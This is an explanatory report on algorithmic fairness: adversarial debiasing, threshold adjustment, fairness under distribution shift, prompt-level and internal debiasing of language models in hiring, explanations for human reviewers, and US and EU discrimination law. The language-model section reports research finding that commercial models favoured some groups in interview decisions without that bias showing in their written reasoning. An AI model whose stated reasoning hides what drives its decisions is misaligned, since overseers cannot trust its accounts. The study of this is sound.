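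It is hard to judge how often this happens in practice. Liu and colleagues and Eberhard and colleagues both test adversarial debiasing on Adult but report the disparity only for sex. Giving the adversary every combination of attributes would cover more groups, but many would be so small that a developer could learn little from them, as with the nine cases in the diabetes study.

### Adjusting the cut-offs instead

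The simplest alternative keeps the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off score, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. The two methods make identical decisions in the earlier toy example, which is an easy case. Adversarial debiasing produced Model C, which scores people as 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, where u is a test score and r is the group. With a cut-off of 0, Model C selects people in group 0 whose u is above −1 and people in group 1 whose u is above 0. The ordinary Model B, which scores people as 0.75u + 0.3, makes the same selections with a cut-off of −0.45 for group 0 and 0.3 for group 1.

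Eberhard and colleagues found something similar with real data. They froze an ordinary model and trained a second one to adjust its scores, using an adversary but no true outcomes. On all three datasets, the adjusted model's accuracy was within 0.1 points of full adversarial debiasing, at nearly the same impact ratio.

Liu and colleagues tested both adversarial debiasing and Hardt and colleagues' adjustment method on the Adult dataset. Because Liu's team was promoting neither, this comparison is less suspect than the one with their own method. The gaps are in percentage points.

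| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| Adjustment after training | 80.3% | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Penalty on the demographic parity gap | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |

Adjustment after training gave much smaller gaps than adversarial debiasing but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The method in the last row adds the demographic parity gap directly to the training loss. It nearly closed that gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap.

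The strongest general evidence for adjusting a model's outputs comes from Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks and identified the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, where no other model was fairer without being less accurate. In every task, they could match any of these trade-offs by adjusting the most accurate model's outputs. They measured fairness as equal error rates, so the finding may not hold for demographic parity. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of models trained on privacy-protecting synthetic data, also found that methods acting during training gave smaller corrections than methods acting before or after it.

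Adjustment can also fail. Narla counted each model on each dataset as one case. Adjusting for demographic parity narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 cases that started with a gap above 20 points, but widened it in three of the four that started below 5. In one agricultural lending model, the gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A developer whose model is already close to parity may therefore do better not to adjust it.

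Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. One test set contained a single Native American defendant, whose result could determine the largest gap by itself. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people, all four failures became improvements. The fifth happened because Narla had set the cut-offs on the same records used to train the model, a random forest that had almost memorised them. With cut-offs chosen on separate records, the model's gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3.

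Separate cut-offs also require the decision-maker to know each applicant's group and openly apply different standards to different groups. Adversarial debiasing needs group labels only during training, if the model doesn't take the group as an input. A lender or employer that can't collect or use group labels when it makes decisions therefore has a practical reason to accept adversarial debiasing, even though it is less predictable.

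## Whether debiasing carries over to other populations

A hospital that buys a debiased model will use it on its own patients, who usually differ from the people in the developer's data. This difference, called a distribution shift, can reopen a gap between groups that debiasing had closed, even if the model's overall accuracy does not fall.

Developers often don't check whether debiasing carries over to other populations. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of ways to reduce bias in medical AI. Only four had fully tested their method on external data, meaning data from a site, place or period outside the training data. One of those four addressed differences in how laboratories stain tissue rather than differences between groups of people.

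### How a fair model can become unfair

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in two groups, and 30 percent of each group has a positive outcome (Y = 1). The model satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. At a new site, group a's base rate is still 0.30, but group b's is only 0.15. If the error rates stay the same, the selection rates are

- group a: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.28
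- group b: 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.19

Equalized odds still holds, but the impact ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.68.

Error rates can also change when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of severe cases of a disease and 50 percent of mild ones, in both groups. At the training hospital, half the cases in each group are severe, so the true positive rate is 0.70 for both. At another hospital, the mix is the same for group a, but only a fifth of group b's cases are severe. Group a's true positive rate stays at 0.70, while group b's drops to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, even though the model still detects severe and mild cases at the same rates as before. An adversary trained for equal opportunity on the model's yes-or-no decisions at the first hospital would have had no gap to correct.

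Debiasing can also create a disparity at a new site. In the earlier artificial data, group 1 had higher average ability than group 0, and Model C reached demographic parity by giving group 1 a lower score than group 0 for the same test result. Suppose both groups at the new site have the ability distribution that group 0 had in training. Model B, which ignores group membership, then treats them equally, while Model C still subtracts points from group 1.

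| | Model B (no debiasing) | Model C (debiased) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates in training population, groups 0 and 1 | 61%, 84% | 76%, 76% |
| Impact ratio in training population | 0.73 | 1 |
| Selection rates at new site, groups 0 and 1 | 61%, 61% | 76%, 50% |
| Impact ratio at new site | 1 | 0.66 |

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions that guarantee a gap stays the same from one site to another. For demographic parity, the model's inputs must have the same distribution at both sites within each group. For equalized odds, the inputs must have the same distribution at both sites among people in the same group with the same outcome. The base-rate example meets the condition for equalized odds but not the one for demographic parity, and the disease example meets neither.

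A change in the sizes of the groups doesn't by itself widen the gap between their rates, because each rate is calculated within a group. For example, a hospital with twice the usual share of older patients won't see a wider gap between age groups for that reason alone.

### A limit on how far the gap can grow

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculated how bad the gap can get when the population changes by a limited amount. Their simplest result is for label shift, where base rates change but people with a given outcome otherwise look the same as before. Equalized odds then survives intact. For two groups, the gap in selection rates satisfies

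gap at new site ≤ gap at home + Σ B_g · |TPR_g − FPR_g|

where B_g is the largest possible change in group g's base rate, TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, and the sum runs over both groups. In the base-rate example, this gives 0 + 0.15 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.09, exactly the difference between 0.28 and 0.19.

The bound is often pessimistic because it covers the worst case. If both groups' base rates fell by 0.15, it would allow a gap of 0.18, although the two groups' selection rates would remain equal. It also implies that accurate models are more exposed to changes in base rates. The multiplier |TPR − FPR| is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for random guessing, which doesn't depend on who is qualified.

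A different bound applies to covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcome does not:

gap at new site ≤ gap at home + Σ √(s_g · (1 − s_g) · V_g)

Here s_g is group g's selection rate in the home population. V_g is the variance, over the home population, of the ratio of how common each kind of person is at the new site to how common they are in the home population. If half of group b works full-time in the home population but only a quarter does at the new site, the ratio is 0.5 for full-time workers and 1.5 for part-time workers, so V_b is 0.25. With a home selection rate of 0.28, group b's rate can move by at most 0.22 under the bound. Even if the model selected only full-time workers, the rate would move by 0.14, so the bound can be loose.

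To use either bound, a developer has to know in advance how much each group will change and what kind of change it will be. The disease example breaks the label-shift assumption because group b's patients have milder disease than before, so equalized odds fails even though the theorem implies it would be preserved under label shift. Chen, Raab and colleagues add that a developer can't simply combine the two bounds when base rates and inputs both shift.

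They tried the bounds on 1.6 million US census records, using models that predict income. For models trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data from the same state, the label-shift bound overestimated the change in the gap between men and women but was of the right order of magnitude. For models moved from one state to another, the covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only at some cut-offs.

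### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment on real data, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering every combination of four prediction tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three seeds. Two of the six methods use an adversary to remove group information from the model's internal representation. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For specific diseases, they measured the gap between groups in how often a model missed the disease. For the "No Finding" task, they measured the gap in how often a model called ill patients healthy.

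On the Boston data, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training and some other debiasing methods could close this gap while keeping diagnostic performance similar.

Fairness in Boston carried over to other populations for only some tasks and attributes. The researchers correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on external data for each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 settings and below 0.5 in another three. Overall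 diagnostic performance, by contrast, carried over well in every setting. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that is accurate on its own patients is also fair to them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose among models with good diagnostic performance when only the Boston data are available. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller average gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. When they took the model with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, one of the adversarial methods had the smallest average gap on the external datasets.

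This is compatible with the finding that fairness in Boston is an unreliable guide, because a model can have a small gap and still encode group membership. Model C, for example, has a small gap because it uses group membership to offset some other difference between the groups. That offset is the right size only for the population the model was trained on. A model with little information about group membership is less able to make such offsets, so it is less exposed to this problem when the population changes. It can still fail as in the disease example, where the model doesn't use group membership. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but didn't test it directly.

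The selection rule warrants caution because the researchers measured group information with logistic regression. Parikh and colleagues' X-ray results showed that a linear classifier can miss information that other classifiers detect easily. The rule's reported p-value, about 10⁻⁹³, also greatly overstates the certainty. A rank test on 42 settings can't produce a value that small, so the researchers presumably ran it on their 1,000 random resamples. The rule is a reasonable way to choose between models when no external data exist, but it doesn't guarantee results at any particular hospital.

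Their last analysis splits the gap at a new site into parts:

gap at new site = gap at home + (change in group a's error rate − change in group b's error rate)

In one case, they trained an ordinary model in California to identify patients with no disease and tested it in Boston. The share of ill patients it wrongly labelled healthy differed between women and men by only 0.1 percentage points in California, but by 3.2 in Boston. This share was higher in Boston by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Debiasing the model in California could have done little about this, since there was almost no gap there to remove. A developer would have needed to find out why the change of hospital affected women more.

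### COVID-19 screening at four NHS trusts

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial debiasing more directly in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*. They trained neural networks to predict from blood tests and vital signs whether emergency patients had COVID-19. The training data from Oxford's hospital trust included about 115,000 patients from before the pandemic and 701 with COVID-19 from its first wave. They added an adversary for ethnicity to one network, aiming for equalized odds. They then tested both networks on later patients in Oxford and on patients at three other trusts.

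The table gives the standard deviation of each rate across ethnic groups, so zero would mean equal rates.

| Trust | Patients with COVID-19 | True positive rate spread, without debiasing | With | False positive rate spread, without debiasing | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 0.0387 | 0.0224 | 0.0574 | 0.0539 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 0.0490 | 0.0480 | 0.0361 | 0.0361 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 0.0985 | 0.0975 | 0.0510 | 0.0387 |
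| Bedfordshire | 144 | 0.0964 | 0.0954 | 0.1039 | 0.0970 |

Debiasing reduced the spread of true positive rates by 42 percent in Oxford but by only 1 or 2 percent at the other trusts. The spread of false positive rates fell by 24 percent in Birmingham, by 6 or 7 percent in Oxford and Bedfordshire, and not at all in Portsmouth. Overall performance hardly changed, with AUROC falling by at most 0.01 at any trust.

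Yang, Soltan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improved equalized odds and that their results demonstrate the method's generalisability. None of the eight spreads got worse, so the model did no measurable harm outside Oxford. But for the true positive rate, the share of infected patients in each group that the model detects, almost none of the benefit seen at Oxford carried over to other sites.

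Even the Oxford result is uncertain, because some of the groups are very small. The Oxford test data include only 51 Chinese patients. If COVID-19 was as common among them as among other patients, only four or five had it, and detecting one more case would raise the group's true positive rate by at least 20 points. A single patient could account for the whole improvement. Birmingham had 41 Chinese patients, of whom about two would be expected to have COVID-19. False positive rates depend on uninfected patients, who are far more numerous, so the Birmingham improvement has somewhat better support.

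The Oxford test patients also differ somewhat from the training population, because they came from the second wave of the pandemic and the infected patients in the training data came from the first. If the improvement is real, the debiasing still worked at one trust after several months of change.

In another experiment, the same researchers treated the hospital as the attribute to hide, so that the model would work equally well at all four trusts. They trained and tested it on patients from all four, so the result can show whether debiasing evens out performance among hospitals the model was trained on, but not how it would perform at a new one.

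### A correction that backfired in another unit

Patients in another ward of the same hospital can be a new population. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict which intensive care patients would stay more than three days, using 17,641 patients from the general units of a Boston hospital. They tested it on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's two cardiac units. In both the general and cardiac units, accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups.

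They corrected the model for equalized odds across age groups by adjusting its predictions after training. This technique differs from adversarial debiasing but has the same aim. In the general units, the correction cut the equalized odds gap to almost zero and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. Correcting for demographic parity also eliminated the gap in the general units but slightly widened it in the cardiac units.

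A possible reason is that, before correction, patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than patients of other ages in the general units but better ones in the cardiac units. A correction that favoured them in the general units would add to the advantage they already had in the cardiac units. An adversary for the general units would have been trained on the same misleading data, so there is no reason to expect it to do better.

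Large gaps between groups can also appear in a new population when the original one showed almost none. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on skin photographs from two US states, without debiasing. Its accuracy differed between age groups by only 1.05 points in those states, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a causal graph for each task, showing which variables influence which. For each variable, they reweighted the data so that its causes had the same distribution at both sites, then tested whether the variable still differed. In the skin data, the shift affected all three parts of the graph, and none of the conditions for fairness to carry over held. The Colombian patients were older, but the sex ratio was similar. Three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in how common they were at a given age and sex.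 The images also differed. For example, older women with one common type of benign growth had a median of three photographs in the US data and five in the Colombian data.

A developer with a modest sample from the new site could run the same tests before using a model there. A detected change is a useful warning. Failing to detect one is less informative, because the sample may be too small to reveal a change, and the result also depends on a causal graph that the developer has to assume.

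### Twenty years of change in census data

Many of the results in earlier sections come from the Adult dataset, which describes Americans in 1994. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, trained models on it and tested them on census data from 2015. The table shows the gap between men and women, measured as the sum of the differences in their false positive and false negative rates, in percentage points.

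| Training method | Gap on Adult | Gap on 2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.45 | 14.65 |
| Adversarial, on the internal representation (LAFTR) | 11.96 | 14.80 |
| Adversarial debiasing, on the output | 5.92 | 12.35 |
| CUMA, the method proposed in the paper | 4.77 | 8.20 |

Adversarial debiasing beat ordinary training by 9.5 points on the old data but by only 2.3 points on the 2015 data, losing about three-quarters of its benefit. The version that debiases the representation lost all of its benefit. This is a little surprising, because its inventors designed it to produce representations that other developers could reuse for new tasks.

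The paper reports the variation between runs only for CUMA. Results from adversarial debiasing can vary a great deal from one seed to the next, so the remaining 2.3 points could be due to chance. The outcome may also have changed in meaning. The outcome in Adult is whether a person earns more than $50,000, and prices rose by about 60 percent between 1994 and 2015. If the 2015 test used the same threshold, it counted many people as high earners whose incomes, adjusted for inflation, would have fallen below $50,000 in 1994.

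CUMA (curvature matching) keeps the adversary and adds a third term to the training loss. This term compares how sharply the loss curves around the model's current weights for each group. Wang, Hong and colleagues found that the curvature was often much larger for the minority group, and they take high curvature as a sign that a model's errors will grow quickly when the data change. Making the two groups' curvatures similar should therefore make their errors grow at similar rates. Even with CUMA, the fairness gap rose from 4.77 to 8.20 points.

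Adversarial debiasing can also equalise a rate over the whole population while leaving gaps within parts of it, a weakness that Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) address in *On the Fairness Road*. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of men at every age, 50 percent of younger women and 70 percent of older women. If half the women are young, the approval rate is 60 percent for both sexes. If the model is then used where 80 percent of women are young, the women's rate falls to 54 percent while the men's stays at 60. Grari and colleagues found gaps within subgroups in debiased models for Adult and COMPAS, and the largest were often in small age groups.

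Their method, ROAD, makes training concentrate on people whose group the adversary identifies most easily. In the simpler of its two versions, each person's weight is

weight = exp(−L/τ) / average of exp(−L/τ) over the person's group

where L is the adversary's loss for that person and τ controls how uneven the weights can be. Suppose a group contains two people, for whom the adversary's losses are 0.2 and 0.7. With τ = 0.5, their weights are 1.46 and 0.54, so the model works harder to hide the group of the person whom the adversary finds easier. With τ = 5, the weights are 1.05 and 0.95, close to ordinary adversarial debiasing. With τ = 0, the fuller version of the method collapsed on the COMPAS data into a model that gave everyone the same prediction.

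On the original Adult test data, most methods offered similar trade-offs between accuracy and equalized odds, with CUMA slightly ahead. On data from 2014 and 2015, ROAD did best. But the comparison shows each method's best trade-offs across many settings. A developer in 1994 would have had to choose one setting without seeing the later results.

### What other transfer methods need to know

CUMA and ROAD use no information about the new population, and neither guarantees that fairness will carry over. Methods with stronger claims usually require data from the new site or assumptions about it. The table draws mainly on the review by Schrouff and colleagues.

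| Approach | What the developer needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only inputs that meet the conditions for fairness to carry over | A causal graph of what differs between the sites | Doesn't work if base rates change, given their causes |
| Adapt the training to the new mix of inputs | Records from the new site, without outcomes | Assumes that inputs predict outcomes in the same way at both sites |
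| Add a second adversary that tries to identify the site | Records from both sites | Ensures fairness only for certain tasks, and only if nothing but the inputs changes |
| Fine-tune the model, or train it to adapt quickly | A small set of records with outcomes from the new site | Produces a separate model for each site |

In the intensive care example, Schrouff and colleagues found that keeping only safe inputs would have left the model with none. It would then have treated all patients the same, because it would have used no information about them.

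Another option is to train on data from more places. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tried this with intensive care records from 12 American hospitals in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group at the first hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but nearly always reduced it for patients of other races. At another, the extra data improved predictions for White patients but sometimes made them considerably worse for Black patients.

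Accuracy for a group did not reliably improve when the data added from a second hospital contained more of its members, or when the added patients resembled those at the first hospital. Accuracy did track whether the model's average prediction for a group matched the group's actual base rate. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining added data with an adjustment of the predicted probabilities after training. They did not test adversarial debiasing, but their results suggest that a larger and more varied training set won't necessarily solve the transfer problem.

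Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built *Face4FairShifts* to test fairness under shift, using 100,000 images of faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on three of the styles to judge whether a face was elderly, and tested them on the fourth. Of the six methods they tried, all designed for this kind of problem, the best still left a gap of 12.5 percentage points between men and women in the share of faces labelled elderly.

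Switching from photographs to sketches is a much bigger change than switching cameras, and it isn't a change of population in the usual sense. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of these six methods than about what would happen to a hiring or lending model. Lin and colleagues tested an adversarial debiasing baseline only in a separate experiment that mixed all four styles, so their results don't show how well it would work on an unfamiliar style.

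### Language models and realistic prompts

Developers can't easily retrain a large language model for each use, so they often try to debias it by telling it in the prompt not to discriminate. This debiasing carries over if the instruction still works when the rest of the prompt changes.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They gave each model the same CVs with names that suggested different races and sexes, along with one of four instructions against bias. The instructions worked with short, simple prompts, as earlier studies had found, and the four open models they tested had racial gaps in interview rates below about 2 percentage points.

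The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. They stayed about the same size when the researchers removed all the language about diversity from Meta's description, which means this language did not cause them.

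Small changes to the prompt had hard-to-predict effects. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants. The gap was not visible in the models' written reasoning. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name reversed the decision for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning didn't mention race or sex in any of those cases.

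These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have smaller or different gaps. The general problem is likely to outlast these models, because employers can combine job, company and instructions in far more ways than anyone can test. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports a similar failure on a different task, answering questions designed to reveal stereotypes. None of the prompting strategies it tested on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, consistently stopped the model's existing biases from carrying over across demographic groups. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten language models and found that reducing bias on one attribute can also increase it on another.

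Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's internal representations. They ran short, artificial texts about people of different races through a model and averaged its representations for each race. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that is associated with race. While the model processes a CV, the method moves each representation v along that direction to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

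v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the representation's position along the direction. If texts about Black people average 3 on this scale and texts about White people average −1, the method moves every representation to the midpoint, 1. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex.

The correction kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every realistic test, and usually below 1. Most models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points on a standard test of general knowledge, but one lost 3.7. The researchers had found the directions using artificial texts with names and explicit labels, but the correction also worked on real CVs, including some in which the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network.

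A similar approach has been less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed race-related information from two small language models and roughly halved the bias, but the benefit carried over poorly to differently worded prompts. The success on CVs may therefore depend on the method, the models or how much the wording changes.

An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply this correction itself, because it requires access to the model's internal workings. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open models. Like Barach's reruns of a hiring model, their tests change only the signals of race and sex, so they don't measure the gap between groups among an employer's actual applicants.

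## What reviewers, regulators and courts can conclude from these outputs

Many employers and lenders have a person review an algorithm's recommendations, partly to catch unfair ones. Some show the reviewer an explanation of each recommendation. In experiments, such explanations have changed how fair people think a system is without helping them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### Experiments with human reviewers

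In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl recruited 600 people online and showed each person 14 short biographies. An AI guessed whether each biography belonged to a professor or a teacher. Participants then gave their own answer and earned a small bonus for each correct one.

A third of the participants saw only the AI's guess. The others also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that mattered most. Half of them saw explanations from a model that used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other half saw explanations from a model that used words associated with gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". Both models made the same 14 guesses, so only the explanations differed. Eight guesses were right. In the six errors, both models followed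 stereotypes by labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants labelled professors as teachers | 19.3 points | More than 19.3 points | 9.7 points |

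Someone who accepted every guess the AI made would have been right 57 percent of the time, so people were little more accurate than the AI, with or without explanations. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but fairness ratings differed by one point between two models that made identical recommendations.

Participants who gave the lowest ratings also overrode more of the AI's guesses, 52 percent compared with 31 percent for those who gave the highest. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a guess than people who saw job-related ones. But as ratings fell, participants overrode correct guesses as readily as wrong ones.

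Gendered words narrowed the gap because they led participants to label more women as professors and more men as teachers, whatever their real jobs were. This helped because the researchers had chosen biographies on which all the AI's errors followed stereotypes. If the errors had gone against stereotypes, the same distrust of the AI would probably have widened the gap.

A reviewer can recognise "husband" as a gendered word, but proxies are harder to spot. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations helped people notice bias when a model used a protected attribute directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling participants about the model's bias and the proxy's correlation with the protected attribute helped them recognise the unfairness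 and make fairer decisions. A reviewer may therefore gain more from a plain statement of an audit's results than from a list of attributions.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that such results occur because an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person check whether the recommendation is correct. Someone solving a maze can check a highlighted route by following it, but a recruiter who learns that experience added 0.2 to an applicant's score can't use that number to check whether the applicant would do the job well.

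Professional reviewers with training and more time might do better than people recruited online. An employer who relies on such reviewers to correct a biased tool should still measure the final decisions, since they may narrow the tool's disparities, widen them or leave them unchanged.

### What researchers have claimed for explanations

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorts the claims made in 175 articles published since 2016 into seven types. Some articles claim that explanations bring about fairness in general. Others claim that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources, reduce it or judge it for themselves. The remaining two claims are that explanations make a system seem fairer and that they let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice.

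Deck and colleagues found that many of these claims are vague or overstate what the methods can do. Explanations that make a system seem fairer are a benefit only if the system is fair. If the system is unfair, a regulator should want explanations to lower people's opinion of it.

SHAP and LIME attributions aren't enough to show that a decision process is fair. People often defend them on that ground, while accepting that they don't measure outcomes. Psychologists who study fair procedures list six components: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and the chance to correct mistakes. Attributions may help with the suppression of bias, but they don't give a rejected applicant a way to appeal.

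Deck and colleagues ask anyone who claims a fairness benefit to name the method, the kind of fairness, how the method helps and who gains. The claim "SHAP shows that our model is fair" does not meet this standard. A lender could meet it by claiming that SHAP helps staff find which inputs lowered a rejected applicant's score compared with approved applicants, so that the applicant receives accurate reasons.

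### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools used in hiring and promotion. The city's rules under it took effect in July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Under the *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an employer can't use such a tool if its last bias audit was more than a year ago. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit must at least calculate each category's selection rate and impact ratio.

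SHAP and LIME output can't supply the impact ratios that New York City's Local Law 144 requires, and neither can a vendor's assurance that it used adversarial debiasing. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under another law.

Enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller called it "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. Employers also have discretion over whether the law covers them, so a missing audit report may mean only that an employer decided it was exempt. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale tells clients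 to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law gives attributions a more direct use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. Like a local explanation, this duty concerns one decision and the model behind it.

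Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons in more than one way. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In this invented example, the two comparisons give different main reasons.

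| | Income | Length of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average, all applicants | 25 | 30 |
| Average, applicants just above the cut-off | 22 | 36 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 15 | 10 |
| Shortfall against those just above the cut-off | 12 | 16 |

For a score that adds up points, an applicant's shortfall on each factor is the comparison group's average points minus the applicant's points. This equals the interventional SHAP value with the sign reversed, with the comparison group as the background data. A lender that uses SHAP therefore has to choose a comparison group, as lenders with ordinary scorecards already did. It should fix that group in advance and explain the model that made the decision, since a retrained version can give a different main reason.

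FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models and reported the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Some tools reliably identified inputs that strongly affected refusals, even in complex models. But the tools varied in quality, and none was best for every purpose.

The tools were less useful for reducing disparities. Dropping the inputs they linked to a gap between groups worked less well than automatically training many alternative models and comparing their accuracy and fairness. This fits the census results in earlier sections, where researchers removed sex from a model's inputs and the model relied on other inputs instead.

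### Disparate impact in American courts

Disparate-impact theory has lost much of its support in the federal government. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 2025 put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. The Justice Department went further in a June 2026 opinion, rejecting the four-fifths guidelines. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in late 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B.

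In employment, the disparate-impact theory remains in the text of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which neither an executive order nor a Justice Department opinion can repeal. Workers can still sue, and some states have their own laws. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes the best-known case. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its tools, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. In June 2026 the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

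A Title VII disparate-impact case has up to three stages, and each calls for different evidence:

- **The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.** This requires selection rates by group. Attributions may help to identify which part of the tool is responsible.
- **The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.** A large attribution to a test score shows that the model uses the test. The employer still needs evidence that people with higher scores do the job better.
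- **The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met the same need.** A debiased model with similar accuracy and a smaller measured disparity could be such an alternative.

Title VII also limits what an employer can do about a disparity. It forbids adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex and certain other attributes. This rules out the separate cut-offs that often worked well in the experiments on census data. An adversarially debiased model that doesn't take the group as an input is easier to defend legally, though an opponent could still object to the use of group labels in training.

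### Discrimination and explanation in EU law

A claimant who alleges indirect discrimination under EU law has to compare the disadvantaged group with others, which a set of attributions doesn't do.

An attribution of zero to sex doesn't rule out direct sex discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A hiring model could penalise pregnancy even if sex isn't one of its inputs.

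Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, compared the information provided by explanations fitted after training with the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They concluded that these methods are often useful but can't be the sole guarantee that a model's outcomes are fair. For indirect discrimination, even a perfectly accurate explanation isn't enough on its own.

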